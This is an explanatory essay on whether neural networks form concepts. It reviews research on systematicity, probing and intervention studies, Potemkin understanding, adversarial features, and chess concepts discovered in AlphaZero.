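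The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* was scheduled to start in July 2026 and accept entries until 25 October, with a workshop on 11 December, according to its website. Its results will measure how well people can predict robustness, but a winning method need not provide evidence about mechanisms, because the rules allow contestants to use output probabilities and other statistics that don't depend on a model's internal workings.

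Contestants' classifiers might succeed by learning to recognise which model they were given, much as the pneumonia network recognised the hospital. The website describes a choice between two models for each problem, one that passed the organisers' robustness checks and one known to rely on a misleading pattern. The public examples cover every type of model in the private test, so this shortcut could work there too. The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model, which should expose it. An entry would be more convincing if it distinguished robust answers from fragile ones within a single model, and then made a fragile answer robust by changing the internal state it had identified.

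## Can networks recombine what they represent in new ways?

Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used facts like this to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. They called this link between abilities systematicity, which is close to the Generality Constraint. A network that has one state for Ann and can use it in any role has something much more like a concept than a network that needs a separate state for every sentence about her.

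### What Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe systematicity as a link between abilities. Anyone who can understand one of the sentences about Ann and Bill can also understand the other. There are no "punctate" minds that understand only one, and a theory of the mind should explain why.

If the mind works with symbols, it is easy to explain why someone who can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Bill introduced Claire to Ann. Suppose the mind stores the first thought as *I*(*a*, *b*, *c*), where *I* stands for introducing and the letters stand for Ann, Bill and Claire. To build this formula, it needs a symbol for each person and a rule for putting symbols into the three slots, and with these it can also build *I*(*b*, *c*, *a*). Symbols explain inferences in the same way.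 A rule that replaces *a* with "someone" gives "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", and the rule applies to any other name. A network, however, may represent the whole sentence by a pattern of activation that has no separate part for Ann. Nothing in its design then ensures that if it can represent one of the two sentences, it can represent the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, since it could implement a symbolic system. They wanted to know why a mind must be systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A table with four entries would handle this language, but it would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences, because a table with three entries is just as easy to make.

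The symbolic explanation also has a weakness, because one could design a symbolic system in which only Ann can fill the first slot. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that this takes an additional rule, which would need a justification. That seems fair, but the explanation then rests on an assumption about which rules a mind is likely to have. A defender of networks could similarly argue that if training on varied examples reliably produces parts that a network can reuse, the training explains why the network is systematic. The defender would then have to say what kind of training is enough.

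Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, agreed that networks are not automatically systematic. He proposed networks that use an operation called the tensor product to combine a vector for a role with a vector for whatever fills it. Such a network represents Ann differently when she introduces someone than when she is introduced, but it uses the same vector for Ann to build both representations.

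### Degrees of systematicity

Tests of systematicity vary a lot in difficulty. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, recommend a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. On this scale, a system has weak systematicity if it can process new combinations of words when each word appeared in the same grammatical position in training. For example, after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John".

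Quasi-systematicity extends this ability to sentences with embedded clauses, such as "Jim knows that Mary loves John", but only when each word is in a position it occupied in training. A strongly systematic system can also handle words in new positions. If "octopus" appeared only as a subject in training, the system can still process sentences in which the word is the object, even inside an embedded clause. Hadley thought strong systematicity came closest to what people do.

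A test of recombination can be less demanding than it looks. SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, has 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", which a network must turn into sequences of actions. Even when Lake and Baroni held back a random 98% of the commands from training, every test command without an "and" had appeared in training, on average eight times. Vegner and colleagues therefore suspect that this random split tests only weak systematicity. In a harder version, the network sees one word only by itself in training and must then use it in longer commands. But other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on SCAN.

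Vegner and colleagues also distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representation, much as Chomsky distinguished performance from competence. A network may behave unsystematically even though one part of it has suitable representations, because a later part doesn't use them properly.

### Lake and Baroni's network

In 2023 Lake and Baroni claimed in *Nature* to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a standard transformer on many tiny artificial languages, in which some nonsense words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on the discs. Each training item contained worked examples from one language and a new phrase to translate. The network's weights stayed fixed during testing, so it had to work out each new language from the examples in its input. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality.

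The main test languages used three operations. With ordinary colour words in place of the nonsense words, they work like this:

| Operation | Phrase | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Thrice | red thrice | red red red |
| Surround | red surround blue | red blue red |
| After | red after blue | blue red |

In a test reported by Lake and Baroni, one colour word appeared in the examples only by itself. The network then had to translate longer phrases that combined the word with operations. Lake and Baroni reported that their best network was perfectly systematic, while GPT-4 got only 58% right.

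Goodale and Mascarenhas tested other phrases using the published network and code. Suppose blue is the colour that has appeared only by itself. "Red surround blue after blue thrice" should give "blue blue blue red blue red". Across all the ways of assigning words to colours, the network produced this answer 46% of the time, or 64% when the worked examples came in shuffled order. If another possible grouping of the words also counts as correct, these figures rise to 70% and 86%. Yet in the same languages, the network correctly translated "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs only in its first word.

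They then generated 100 phrases at random. The network translated 51 of them correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. Accuracy also depended on irrelevant details. On the phrase above, with the examples in a fixed order, it was 62% when green was the colour that had appeared by itself and 16% when yellow was.

Changes to the operations caused more serious failures. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn an operation that repeated a disc nine times, or one that left a single disc unchanged. For these operations, it could not even copy a translation that was already in its input. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any operations that produced exactly four discs. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training included operations that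 produced three and five discs.

The network could have failed with nine discs because of a limit on how much it can produce, much as a person might lose count, but that doesn't explain why it failed with one and four. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, so they can only guess that people would do better, though it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat something three or five times but not four.

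The experiments show that this network lacks the systematicity that Lake and Baroni claimed for it. They give weaker support to the broader conclusion that current general-purpose networks do not behave systematically, because Goodale and Mascarenhas tested only one training method. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni measured only behaviour, so even a perfect score would not have shown why the network was systematic.

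### Lovering and Pavlick's tests

Looking inside a network might answer that question. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned some of Fodor's conditions on concepts into experiments on pictures of simple shapes. Each picture belonged to one of 18 classes, defined by layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (oval, rectangle or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). The classes had made-up names. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines.

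The researchers tested five image networks. Three had already learned from large collections of labelled or captioned images, and two had learned only from these shapes. A linear classifier predicted the class name from each network's final activations.

The test for groundedness checked whether the names depended on the right properties. Lovering and Pavlick made sets of pictures that differed in one property, such as shape, but kept the positions and sizes the same. The networks named about 98% of them correctly. The researchers then made colour a misleading clue by giving 99% of the training pictures in each class the same colour. The three pretrained networks still scored about 75% on pictures without this link between colour and class, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

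Probes were trained on a few classes and tested on others to see whether the networks reuse what they represent. For example, a probe might learn to tell the three layouts apart using pictures of clean ovals, then have to recognise them in pictures of fuzzy rectangles. The probes were right about 75% of the time after training on one such set of classes, and more often after training on several. The networks therefore seem to represent "vertical" in much the same way whatever the shape.

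The test for modularity used erasure, as in the BERT experiments on grammatical number. After the researchers erased layout from the activations, a probe could no longer recover it, but other probes could usually still recover shape and outline. So layout was at least partly separable from the rest of the representation.

All five networks failed the causal test. If the classifier relies on the part of the network that represents layout, erasing that part should make it confuse classes that differ only in layout. But the classifier still distinguished those classes far better than chance. Erasing more directions made it worse at everything, including recognizing shapes and outlines.

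One possible explanation is that the networks have separate states for whole combinations, such as "horizontal ovals", as well as for the parts, and that the classifier uses only the states for combinations. This would resemble the table of four sentences. But Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that the result may instead come from a flaw in the erasure. In their main results they erased only the most prominent direction, whereas erasing grammatical number from a layer of BERT required removing at least 17.

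The classifier was not part of the networks with earlier training, which had never had to name a dax. For these networks, the result shows that the probe and the classifier use different directions, not that the networks ignore their representation of layout.

Even a passing result would have been limited evidence of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because the order of the parts makes no difference in this task. "Horizontal" and "row of ovals" describe the same thing in either order, whereas swapping the names in "Ann introduced Bill" changes who introduced whom.

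### Variables that work for any token

Language models provide better causal evidence about roles. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B continues patterns such as ABA ("cup moss cup"), where the third item repeats the first, and ABB ("cup moss moss"), where it repeats the second. They gave the model two complete examples of one pattern and had it finish a third. They drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words were no help. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

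Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages, each involving a different group of attention heads. In early layers, some heads replace each token with something like a variable, which records its role in the pattern. In middle layers, other heads predict which variable should come next. In later layers, a third group finds the token with that role in the unfinished example and outputs it.

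To test this, they patched activations between prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Cup moss cup" follows ABA and "moss cup cup" follows ABB, but both end in "cup". If the heads at that last word pass on only which word it is, swapping their outputs should change nothing. If they pass on its role, the model should start following the other pattern. The researchers measured the effect as

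*s* = (*f*\*[*y*\*] − *f*\*[*y*]) − (*f*[*y*\*] − *f*[*y*])

Here *f* and *f*\* are the model's raw scores before and after the swap, *y* is the original answer, and *y*\* is the answer that fits the other pattern. If the original answer scores 4 points higher than the other before the swap and 3 points lower after it, *s* is 3 − (−4) = 7.

The swaps had the expected effects in the expected places, first at the last word of each example in early layers and then at the end of the prompt in middle layers. The early heads also produced similar outputs for words with the same role and different outputs for the same word in different roles. This is good evidence of what Shea calls a non-content-specific step, because the same heads do the same thing whatever the tokens mean.

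However, the variables are very simple. They distinguish whether an item matches the first item or the second, and Yang and colleagues think the early heads do this by recording the position of the matching token. The result does not show that the model has similar variables for who introduced whom.

### Does varied training explain systematicity?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, come closer to answering Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. They trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB task and varied the training data. To test whether a network had a variable for the role, they averaged its activations at the third token for each pattern, then subtracted one average and added the other. Their flip rate is the share of answers that switched to the other pattern.

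The flip rate rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. It also rose with vocabulary size, from 5% with 100 tokens to close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave some tokens a fixed role during training, so that one token might appear only as A and another only as B. When every token had a fixed role, the networks still got nearly all ordinary test items right, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. The networks had apparently learned which tokens go where. Those with a small vocabulary failed when the roles were reversed, though those with a larger vocabulary could handle the reversal.

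The network's design mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of transformers that seem suited to handling symbols, but the flip rate stayed at 90% or higher. Plain networks without attention heads showed the same signs of using variables.

This suggests that systematicity can come from learning. When the data are varied enough, memorising individual cases or associations stops working, and a mechanism that treats all tokens alike is the efficient solution. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably object that this makes systematicity depend on the network's experience, whereas no human mind seems to lack it. But human experience of language is also very varied, which weakens the objection. A bigger problem is that the explanation covers only two short patterns. Lake and Baroni's network was also trained on varied data, and it still failed on operations just outside its training range.

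### Vectors that carry a task

A network could also recombine whole relations. A function vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a language model's activations, makes the model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The vector in Merullo and colleagues' experiments works similarly. It often changed a country into its capital in new contexts, which suggests that a model can apply one relation to different countries, though not reliably.

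A function vector may encode the format of the answer as well as the relation. If a vector for opposites came from prompts that ask for a single word, it might fail in a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a letter. A concept vector, as meant here, would stay nearly the same in both formats. To show that a model uses one, researchers would have to take the vector from one format and get the right effect in the other. The overlap between circuits for sums in figures and sums in words predicted how well models switched format. This is some evidence that models use concepts that don't depend on format, but it is only a correlation.

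### Invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested recombination by describing fictional languages to models without giving any examples of correct output. People often use "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, to mean that language models only reproduce superficial statistical patterns. Zimmerman's team chose rules whose correct outputs would be very unlikely in ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model and Qwen, which they ran with and without written reasoning before its answer.

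One of their experiments used letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might repeat such pairs just because the prompt lists them, so the team gave models the same list with two different instructions, either to write an ordinary English story or to write in a language made of these pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English stories and 57% in the invented language, so the instruction clearly mattered much more than the list.

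The translation tasks were harder and combined about 15 rules for things like tense, possession and word order. All the models did better than random strings of characters when the answers used letters, and Qwen with written reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly. But performance dropped sharply when the answers used digits and punctuation instead. On a scale where 1 means an exact match with the answer key, Qwen with written reasoning typically scored 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

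These results are hard to explain by superficial patterns alone. But they are evidence only about behaviour, so they don't show whether a model used the same internal state for past tense in both languages. The drop could mean that what the models learned about the rules is tied to familiar symbols. It could also mean that the second task was harder to carry out, since it had more rules and made the models use digits and punctuation in unusual ways.

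### A made-up verb

People can use a new verb in the passive after hearing it only in the active. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested whether people need to know roughly what the verb means to do this. Forty people learned from active sentences which nouns could be the subject of "blorked" and which could be the object. They then had to place the same nouns in new sentences, including passives such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

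In the first experiment, the subjects were all white things and the objects all red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. People were about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones. The result was the same in a second experiment with another forty people, which used buildings as subjects and vehicles as objects, a pattern that fits a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". Wilson and Frank describe the generalisation as essentially categorical.

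Wilson and Frank trained several language models further on the active sentences. In the first two experiments, all of the models were reliably less accurate on passives. In a third, with people as subjects and drinks as objects, some models succeeded, including BERT and a small version of Llama 3.2. Here "blorked" could mean something like "drank", and the models had presumably seen many passive sentences about drinks. They conclude that the models extend a verb to the passive by analogy with verbs of similar meaning, while people can also do it from grammatical form alone.

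The largest model in the comparison had 2.8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current models. The researchers excluded 16 of the 56 people who took part in the first experiment and 22 of the 62 in the second, some of them for failing to learn the active pattern. This was reasonable because the aim was to find out what people do with a pattern once they have learned it, but it makes the human results look more consistent.

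Wilson and Frank's findings also conflict less with Yang and colleagues' than it might seem, because the models learned in different ways. Llama 3 70B worked out its pattern from examples in the prompt, whereas Wilson and Frank's models had to learn "blorked" through changes to their weights. A model may treat arbitrary words alike while it reads a prompt and still store a new verb in its weights in a way that ties it to particular sentences. Giving a large model the active sentences in a prompt and then testing it on passives would help separate the effect of size from that of how the model learns.

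### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A person who can explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is can normally tell whether a poem has one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams for people rely on this kind of link between explaining a concept and applying it. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. A model might misunderstand it in other ways and still pass. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

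In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. When judging whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also failed 40% of the time at both producing examples and editing them. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly said that the lines did not rhyme.

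In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in about 2%.

The researchers give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but they did not measure how often people who can define the concepts fail the same tasks. Many people can define a sonnet but can't write a good one. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may have much lower error rates.

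### Is the concept missing, unused or outcompeted?

GPT-4o seems to have had the concept it misapplied, or part of it, without using it when it wrote its poem. Something in the model distinguished rhymes from non-rhymes when it judged the lines, but did not control which lines it wrote. A model that lacked the concept and had only learned what its definition looks like could also give correct definitions, but that explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o's judgement of its own poem very well. The judgement has to be right, and not just contradict what the model wrote, because a model that judged at random would contradict itself half the time.

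DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, rarely contradicted itself but still misjudged about 24% of the examples researchers gave it. It may have a consistent concept that differs from ours, or it may rely on the same surface pattern to produce examples and to judge them. Its own examples may also have been easy, in which case its consistency on them is weak evidence about harder cases.

The third possibility is that a model represents the concept but other mechanisms sometimes override it. In one of Zimmerman and colleagues' tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb. They chose less related verbs when they were told firmly that the two had to be unrelated than when they were only asked for an irrelevant verb. The models could evidently follow the rule to some extent, but their usual tendency to write related words still affected the result. Likewise, Li and Webb's networks with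 small vocabularies first relied on statistics about individual tokens and developed variables only after much more training.

Competition is probably the best general explanation when a model applies a rule correctly in familiar forms but does worse as the forms become less familiar. It is less convincing for the "Potemkin" errors, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not look inside the models, and the models' partial success in judging examples could come from a surface pattern that usually accompanies the concept.

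Interventions could distinguish the three explanations in a particular case. Researchers could start with poems that a model writes badly but judges correctly, and look for the internal state that determines its judgement. If copying that state into the run in which the model writes the poem made the lines rhyme, the concept was present but unused. If the state was already active during writing, and the lines rhymed only after researchers weakened another component, a competing mechanism had overridden the concept. If no state predicted the model's judgements on new kinds of rhyme, it would be more likely that the model never had the concept.

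## Could a network rely on concepts that people lack?

A model without our concept of rhyme might still judge poems well using a category that nobody has thought to look for. Most tests would miss it, because researchers start from a concept they already have. They need labelled examples to train a probe, and they need a hypothesis about what a state represents before they can plan an interchange intervention.

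Early research on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had this limitation. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, researchers ran positions from about 100,000 human games through the program and used linear probes to look for familiar concepts, such as king safety and material advantage. If a probe for king safety had failed, AlphaZero might still have been handling threats to the king with categories of its own. Similarly, linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT did badly until researchers tried "mine" and "yours", though that distinction was easy to understand once someone had thought of it.

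### Functional concept proxies

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher Florian Boge (2024) proposes the term "functional concept proxy" for a part of a network that isn't a concept but plays the same causal roles as one in every task in some set *T*, though not in at least one task outside *T*. It is a proxy because it replaces the concept only in certain tasks, as a colleague with a proxy vote replaces someone at a meeting but not in the rest of their job.

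One of Boge's examples is a picture-generating network that Bau and colleagues studied in 2018. They found units whose activity matched the places where trees appeared, and as they set more of these units to zero, the network drew fewer trees. In drawing, the units did what a concept of a tree would do. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that a person would never learn a meaningful connection between beds and smudges, and that a network which treats smudges as part of a bedroom has probably learned correlations between pixels, not a concept of a bed. This conclusion seems too quick, because a fault in one part of a network doesn't show what the other parts represent.

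Boge also requires that a thinker be able to enrich a concept by connecting it with others, as students do when they start a course knowing little more than the name of the subject. He doubts that a network could do this by minimising a single loss function. His reasoning comes close to the redescription fallacy, because he infers what a network can do from its training objective. Boge does not claim to have settled the matter, and he expects that attributing concepts to later systems may become easier to defend.

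He deliberately uses the term "functional proxy" broadly. He accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a functional proxy for the concept of a person, because its designers built one in. He finds deep networks special because they develop proxies by themselves, possibly including some for concepts that nobody has yet.

### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans relied on a cue unrelated to arithmetic, which disappeared when the questioner didn't know the answer. Boge describes a similar weakness in a network that outscored people at a pinball video game. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that the network moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over the switch, without needing to use the flippers. On a real pinball machine, a few strong nudges would probably have ended the game.

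In what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans problem, a network relies on something that holds throughout the data and helps it predict, but that people have no concept for. Scientists then have correct predictions that they can't explain. Boge's article opens with a comment on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A staff member of the protein-folding project Foldit wrote that AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly improving anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

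Researchers may be unable to tell from a network's behavior alone whether it has found a real regularity or relies on a cue they missed. They can remove only the cues they have thought of, so the network's success could survive every change they try in either case.

Two experiments that Boge discusses show how much researchers depend on concepts they already have. Chang and colleagues (2018) studied a network for detecting a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They suspected that it relied on a mass that physicists calculate from simpler measurements, so they weighted the collisions to make every mass equally common. If 200 collisions fell in one range of masses and 50 in another, each of the 200 would count a quarter as much as each of the 50. In one simulation, the network then did no better than guessing. In another, this happened only after they also removed information about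 the angles at which electrons and positrons scattered.

Iten and colleagues (2020) trained a network called SciNet to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum. All the information had to pass through three units. After training, one unit tracked the damping constant in the physicists' equation, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was almost inactive. The researchers could recognise the two constants because they knew what to plot the activations against. If physics had lacked these quantities, the researchers would have seen that two units mattered for the prediction, but would have had no names for what those units tracked.

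### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence that networks use patterns unfamiliar to people comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In one case, a faint layer of noise made an image classifier label a panda a gibbon, although people see no difference in the picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such errors, which many researchers regarded as flukes, often occur because the noise changes patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images.

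They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, which is broader than a direction in a network's activations. For a task with two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, they measure how useful a feature is in ordinary conditions, and how useful it remains when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

ordinary usefulness = average of *y* · *f*(*x*)

worst-case usefulness = average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)

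Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for dogs (*y* = 1) and −0.3 for cats (*y* = −1). Its ordinary usefulness is 0.3. If an invisible change can always shift the feature by 0.5 in the wrong direction, its worst-case usefulness is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using it, because it helps reduce the loss.

To test whether features like this are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target label for each training image, usually a wrong one. They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted that label, then relabelled the image to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new classifiers on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

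One version used random target labels, and the other used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog as a cat. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
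| Altered images, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result with random labels may be slightly too high, because Gabriel Goh found that the altered images still contained a little usable information from robust features. The fixed rule gives stronger evidence, because a classifier that had learned from what people see in those images would call an ordinary dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. The actual classifier scored 43.7%, so it had learned a good deal from the invisible patterns, even though the visible ones were matched to the wrong labels.

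Other types of network can also learn these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the types that learned the most from these images, as one would expect if the networks pick up similar patterns.

This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran built some that contain no useful pattern for another network to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

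So ordinary classifiers use patterns that people overlook, since small changes to those patterns change the answers. But a classifier can use a pattern without having a concept, and the experiment doesn't show that any internal state tracks one thing under many appearances or combines with other states. A pattern that can be reversed by a change people can't see is also a poor candidate for a concept.

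### Artefacts or real properties

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether these patterns are artefacts of how people collect or process the data, or real properties of the things in the pictures that only non-human processing can detect.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody did. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". People expect emeralds first examined later to be green, but the observations alone don't favor green over blue. Similarly, if a network identifies cats by a texture people can't see, its past success can't show that the texture is the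 right feature to rely on in new cases.

Ilyas and colleagues' results leave this open, because their test images came from the same collections as their training images. If the people who photographed ships tended to use a certain kind of camera, traces of that camera would predict the label "ship" in both sets. Pictures from other cameras, in other file formats, would be a better test. An artefact can still be worth knowing about, though. For example, a passing siren changes pitch because it is moving relative to the listener, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the siren's speed.

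Some of the patterns may also be less alien than they seem. Buckner cites experiments in which people saw adversarial images and had to pick the label that a computer would give each one. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. Boge replies that the experiments used a selection of images on which people and networks still partly agree.

### Human concepts and single units

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben (2023) examines the view that networks must have learned human concepts, because they can do tasks for which people use them, and that they store these concepts in single units. He thinks many machine-learning researchers accept this view too easily. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. For him, a part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for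 instances of the concept and removing or changing that part changes how the concept affects the network's predictions.

Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. A network that has learned one image task can often learn another from little data, so it must have learned patterns that hold beyond the first task, though these needn't be human concepts. More specific evidence comes from TCAV, a method that trains a linear probe for a concept and then steers along the probe's direction. Kim and colleagues (2018) used it and found that a classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But TCAV needs examples of the concept, so it can't find concepts that people lack. Freiesleben takes the work on adversarial examples as evidence that networks learn such concepts too, and speculates that far more of them are useful for prediction than human ones.

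Freiesleben is more sceptical about single units. Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the region of a picture where a unit was most active with the region where people had marked an object. They scored the match by dividing the overlap by the combined area. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 40, the score is 40/160, or 25%. They counted a unit as matching a concept if it scored above 4%, and even the best examples they showed reached only about 30%. In one network, 37 units matched "airplane". Freiesleben reports that in a follow-up study, removing units lowered performance on particular classes by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

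Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because when units carry the same information, the remaining ones can compensate for those removed as long as some are left. But the concept would then belong to the group, not to any one unit, so his main conclusion would still hold. Someone who inspected units one by one for anything recognisable could then miss familiar concepts as well as unfamiliar ones.

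### Relations between concepts

Tim Räz's *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023) draws a more positive conclusion from some of the same experiments. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its inferential relations to other concepts. For example, someone who knows what a cat is knows that it is an animal and usually has fur. A network that Bau and colleagues trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars developed a detector for aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not one of its labels. Since aeroplanes are relevant to both scenes, Räz thinks the network learned how one concept relates to others, and so learned something about meaning.

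This is a modest kind of inference. When a state raises the scores for "airfield" and "hangar", the network is taking what Shea would call content-specific steps, and the example doesn't require it to reason about aeroplanes in any other way. But the network is still doing more than sorting pictures into the classes in the training labels.

Räz is much less confident that researchers can tell which concept a network has learned. If they choose the best match from a fixed list, the right concept may not be on it, which philosophers call the "bad lot" problem. Letting people look at the pictures doesn't solve this, since many concepts fit the same examples. The network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Räz recommends checking whether several independent methods give the same answer, and building artificial datasets with labels for intermediate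 concepts such as body parts and textures. Pictures of striped tubes without wings would help show whether the network detects aeroplanes or only tubes. But if every method relies on human categories, they could all produce the same wrong name.

Räz also suggests that a network's categories may depend on each other, as colour words do. Languages with fewer colour terms also draw the boundaries between colours in different places, so the range of every term may change. He offers this only as an analogy, but it suggests that a network under different pressures from ours might divide up the world so that few of its categories match any human word.

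### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that could represent concepts people lack. One method compares the line of play that AlphaZero selects with a worse line that it also evaluated, and finds a direction along which the selected line scores higher at each step. This requires no human labels, because AlphaZero's own evaluations determine which line counts as better.

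The search produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers filtered them for novelty and teachability. To check whether a candidate contained information missing from human games, they compared how well activations from human games and from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it. To test whether it could be taught, they trained another network on positions that exemplified the candidate, and kept the candidate if that network got better at new positions of the same kind.

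They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with solutions from AlphaZero, and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters, whom they describe as current or former world champions. The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new ones, on which all four did better.

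Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. With only four players, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts, got used to the puzzles, or learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as that it tends to play quiet moves. A larger study could teach each player half of the concepts and then test every player on all of them. If players improved only on the concepts they had studied, that would suggest the lessons had taught them those specific concepts.

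The teachability test would also exclude any pattern that AlphaZero uses but no other network can learn from examples. The study therefore supports the view that a network can have useful knowledge that people lack but can acquire. It doesn't show whether AlphaZero also relies on anything that people could never learn, which would be the worst case of Boge's problem.

### Testing for a concept without a name

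Suppose researchers find a direction in AlphaZero's activations that corresponds to no idea in the chess literature. They could test whether AlphaZero uses the direction without knowing what it represents. In positions where the direction's value is high, they would lower that value while keeping it within the normal range. If AlphaZero stopped choosing the moves that the direction had favoured, and played as well as before in other positions, it would be relying on the direction.

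Researchers would also need to test the direction on new kinds of cases, such as endgames if they had found it in the middle of games. AlphaZero chooses moves and estimates who will win, so a state that represents something about the position should have consistent effects on both. The state should also make the same contribution when researchers vary the other things AlphaZero represents.

The hardest requirement is a way to tell when the concept applies without reading the activations. A definition would be ideal, but a measurement might be enough, or a set of examples from which people could learn to sort new positions the same way. If the concept applies whenever the direction is active, and only then, AlphaZero can never misapply it.

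A sceptic could object that until someone states such conditions, calling the direction a concept adds nothing to calling it a useful pattern. The invisible patterns in photographs are useful, and many networks learn them, but they may be only fragile correlations.

Calling something in a network a concept leads to different predictions than calling it a useful pattern. A useful pattern only has to help with the task the network learned it for, while a concept should also help with other tasks and keep its role in new combinations. Researchers can test this before they have a name for the concept. People also use many concepts without being able to say when they apply, such as sarcasm, which most of us recognise far more reliably than we could define.

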